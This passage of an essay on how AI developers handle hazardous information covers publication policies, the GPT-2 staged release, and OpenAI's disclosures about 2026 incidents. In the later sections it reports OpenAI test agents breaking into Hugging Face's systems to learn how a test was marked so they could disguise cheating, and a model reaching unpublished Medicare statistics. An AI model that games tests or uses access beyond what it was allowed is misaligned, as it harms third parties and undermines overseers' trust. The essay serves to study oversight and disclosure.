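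His verdict depended on the kind of information. He called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it did not reveal too much else. He generally welcomed openness about a developer's goals and governance, because rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to cut corners. He thought openness about capabilities and forecasts would help society prepare but might also encourage a race. His main doubts were about science and code. The condition he attached to safety techniques is significant, as RLHF shows.

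Bostrom also considered whether a developer could start out open and become more secretive later. Much of what it published early would have spread anyway by the time superintelligence was near, so early openness might do little harm. But a policy that a developer can reverse is not a credible promise to share the benefits. OpenAI, for example, chose a name that signalled openness but later became much more closed.

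### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture, an alignment start-up in London, set rules for its staff on handling hazardous results. Its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up the building of AGI, and explicitly excludes anything that would merely embarrass the company. The policy also covers attention hazards, where drawing attention to an idea creates the risk, so staff had to avoid letting outsiders know that Conjecture was using, or even considering, a published technique for training networks faster.

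Every project had one of three levels.

| Level | Who could know | What release to the next level required |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list | Agreement from everyone on the project and the company's coordinator |
| Private | Members of named groups, such as another alignment organisation | Agreement from everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing, but Conjecture assumed it could never take the information back |

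Connor Leahy, the chief executive, was the coordinator and had access to every secret. Any new project that could conceivably improve AI capabilities started as secret. To let somebody else in, a member spoke to the project's leader and then told the rest of the group. If anyone objected, Leahy decided, and he could also veto a person even if the whole group wanted to let them in.

Conjecture kept the lists short because every extra person makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is

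0.95^30 ≈ 21%

For a group of six, it would be about 74%. Conjecture said it would dismiss anyone who deliberately leaked a secret, including its leaders, but would be lenient about honest mistakes. It also recognised that secrecy is lonely, especially for people whose friends are mostly colleagues, and considered giving everyone some work they could talk about. Staff could say they had a secret project without saying what it was, which Jessica Taylor thought MIRI should have allowed.

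Conjecture published the rules partly so that people could hold the company to them, adding "shame on us if we break this principle". It also expected organisations with similar rules to talk to each other more freely, and wanted readers to suggest improvements.

Publication makes Conjecture only partly accountable. Outsiders can see what it promised, but they would struggle to discover a breach without the lists of who knew each secret. Much also depended on Leahy, who decided whether a leak was deliberate unless he was the suspect. Since everyone on a project had to agree to a release, one member could block it indefinitely. The rule protects against the unilateralist's curse but lets the most cautious member decide.

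### Case-by-case review and shared rules

Anthropic has described a more flexible approach. It weighs each result's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, without assuming that any area of research is automatically safe to publish, and has a formal review for difficult cases. Judging each result separately avoids hiding harmless work just because it resembles something dangerous. However, outsiders know much less about how Anthropic's review works than about Conjecture's rules. Anthropic could say how many papers its reviewers have held back, and for how long, without revealing what was in them.

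Vanessa Kosoy wanted alignment researchers to agree on rules for publishing. She argued that individual researchers should not have to settle such hard questions alone, and that separate policies could lead to a bad result even if each was reasonable by itself. She expected researchers to publish most results as long as no group could build safe AGI alone. Once one group could, it would have stronger reasons for secrecy. She suggested judging a result by how practical it was, how surprising it was and how much it contributed to something that powerful AI still lacked. But a list of those missing pieces might be hazardous, and researchers can't easily debate guidelines they have to keep secret.

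Another researcher suggested publishing a borderline result quietly, with no conference talk, because few people would notice it in such a crowded field. The same researcher advised asking senior colleagues first. This helps by preventing the least careful person from deciding for everyone, but the least careful organisation still can.

Another researcher proposed publishing a result only if it helps safety more, relative to capabilities, than future research in general will. Kosoy pointed out that this test can fail for a group whose results are usually far better than average by that measure. If the group produces a result that is only slightly better than average, it would publish it under this test. But the group would do better to withhold that result, because faster progress in capabilities would leave less time for its more valuable work.

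David Manheim, a policy researcher, objected to safety researchers writing shared rules by themselves. He argued that the rules would affect machine learning researchers, and that people become defensive when others impose guidelines on their work. Kosoy replied that she wanted guidelines only for researchers like herself, and that the wider AI field was the group she wanted to withhold things from.

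Kosoy is right that a small group can decide alone what to say about its own work. But Manheim's objection is stronger when outsiders are likely to make the same discovery, because it then stays secret only if they have also accepted the rule, as American physicists did in 1940.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI made staged release famous with its text generator GPT-2. In February 2019 it published a paper about the model but released only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. The smallest version had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). OpenAI released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases it watched for misuse and gave some outside researchers early access to the larger versions.

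By November OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no strong evidence that anyone had misused it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

Many AI researchers disliked the delay. Some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others complained that academics could not test the model without access to it. The delay also did not stop others from releasing similar models. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released their own version of the full model, built with about $50,000 of computing. Leahy, then a student and three years later the head of Conjecture, had also tried to rebuild the model. He planned to release the result but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

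The lack of misuse doesn't show whether the delay was worthwhile. GPT-2 was probably too weak to help a propagandist much, so an immediate release might have done no harm either. But OpenAI could not be sure of that in February. It also described the decision as an experiment in how to release more dangerous models later, so the delay could have been useful practice even if GPT-2 was harmless.

OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers. From June 2020 approved customers could send it requests, and the company could monitor how they used it and cut off anyone who broke its rules. It could not have withdrawn GPT-2 from people who had downloaded it. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it also withheld the model's size and training method, citing both competition and safety.

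Meta tried to limit access to its LLaMA model that year by giving copies only to researchers who applied. Within about two weeks, somebody put the model online for anyone to download. Conjecture's arithmetic about secrets applies here too, because a model that hundreds of people have copied stays restricted only if they all protect it.

### Restricted access in 2026

Companies now restrict particular uses of a model as well as the model itself, as Anthropic did when it blocked most biology questions to Claude Fable 5. OpenAI filters its public models to stop high-risk hacking. But security teams can apply to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and OpenAI (2026) encourages them to use its models to find weaknesses before attackers do.

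Giving defenders a head start through partial disclosure helps more against hacking than against biological weapons, because a new vaccine takes much longer to develop than a software patch.

The programme was less helpful to Hugging Face in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems. Hugging Face had already begun investigating with its own open-source models when OpenAI's teams made contact, and OpenAI added it to the programme afterwards. An organisation may not know it needs special access until an attack begins. It can use an open model immediately, though attackers can as well.

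Restrictions on customers would not have prevented the attack, because the agents were in an internal test with some of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the most capable model involved, a research prototype it never meant to release. This makes another attack by the same model less likely, but it also prevented outside investigators from questioning or testing the model.

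### What OpenAI disclosed about the Hugging Face attack

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives most of the dates when information came out.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits this publicly |
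| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical account, including code and evidence from its systems |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff give more details at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report, and outside investigators publish one of 91 pages |

OpenAI's first statement could easily have made its monitoring look better than it was. OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but not that the team had done so only after Hugging Face's announcement. Citing the Black Hat talk, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

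The outside investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep them under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and interviewed nine of its researchers. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of model use for the analysis.

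OpenAI at first gave the reviewers only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. They returned twice to examine more data and substantially revised their report each time. To find out how much was still missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Sampling of this kind is a useful check for any reviewer who depends on a company to supply the evidence.

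The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had said in July that its models broke in to get the answers to a test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the test was marked, so that they could disguise their cheating. Guarding the answers better would not have addressed the agents' main reason for breaking in.

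But OpenAI controlled much of what the investigators could examine and publish. The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to examine, all about the models and their behaviour, and could look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public. The investigators had the right to describe these terms, and they stated at the top of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing important without the text acknowledging it. One acknowledged cut concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. Readers could therefore tell where important information was missing.

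The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed errors in the model's work and thought it was sometimes too charitable to the agents. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues could not vouch for this claim because they had not seen the report before it came out and safeguards were outside their remit. Forlini also pointed out that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents.

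A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent review. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested requiring this by law if companies would not agree. METR itself wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

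The critic is right that a company under investigation should not decide which questions are off limits. But the review was voluntary, and without it the public would have had only OpenAI's explanation of why its agents attacked. The investigators were right to accept the terms, mainly because they could tell readers what those terms were.

### OpenAI's delay in telling Australia

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model gained access to unpublished statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI found out in August, while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, by emailing a publicly available address. That was 84 days after the breach and at least ten days after OpenAI learned of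 it. OpenAI said the model had not seen any personal health records.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breach about two weeks later and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays in Canberra, so the government may have been responsible for some of those two weeks.

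OpenAI's Jason Kwon apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI promised to notify the victims of any future breach immediately and said it would support laws requiring companies to report breaches.

Concern about information hazards could hardly justify this delay. OpenAI could have told the government which system its model had entered, when, and what it had seen, without explaining how to repeat the breach. It could have done so privately, before it was ready to tell the public.

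OpenAI had moved much faster in July, when it admitted responsibility one day after finding the evidence. By then Hugging Face had already announced the attack, whereas nobody outside OpenAI seems to have been asking about Medicare. Two cases can't prove that the announcement made OpenAI act faster, but they do support a legal deadline, because a company has the least reason to hurry when it is the only one that knows. The METR and Redwood investigators could not have reported the Medicare breach, because their investigation concerned the Hugging Face attack and the period they could examine began eight days after the breach.

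### Matching the arrangement to the information

One document can contain several kinds of information that need different treatment. A paper on a dangerous ability may include a method for producing it, evidence that it exists and a forecast of when other developers will have it. The researchers could withhold the method and publish the rest.

Forecasts are usually the easiest of these to publish. Bostrom noted that some people would prefer to share forecasts mainly with experts, because a wide public debate might be heated and badly informed. Others think the stakes are too high to leave the decisions to programmers, executives and officials. The second view is stronger when an organisation wants new laws, because those affect everyone.

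| Information | Main reason to withhold it | Main reason to publish it | Arrangement that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A careless developer could use it, and nobody can take it back | Other researchers can correct it and build on it | Show it to trusted outsiders first, publish it if they judge the risk acceptable, and set a date to reconsider anything withheld |
| Evidence of danger | The details could help an attacker | Outsiders can check whether the warning is justified | Publish the design and results of the tests, and show the hazardous details to independent experts |
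| Incident | Others could repeat the attack before anyone fixes the weakness | Victims can protect themselves, and other developers can avoid the same mistake | Tell victims at once and the public soon afterwards, then let outside investigators choose their own questions |
| Forecast | It could encourage developers to race | People can prepare, and can later see whether it was right | Publish it with the reasoning, leaving out any hazardous method |
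| Finances | Named donors may face harassment | Outsiders can look for waste and conflicts of interest | Publish audited accounts and the size of large gifts, and name the donors unless this would endanger them |
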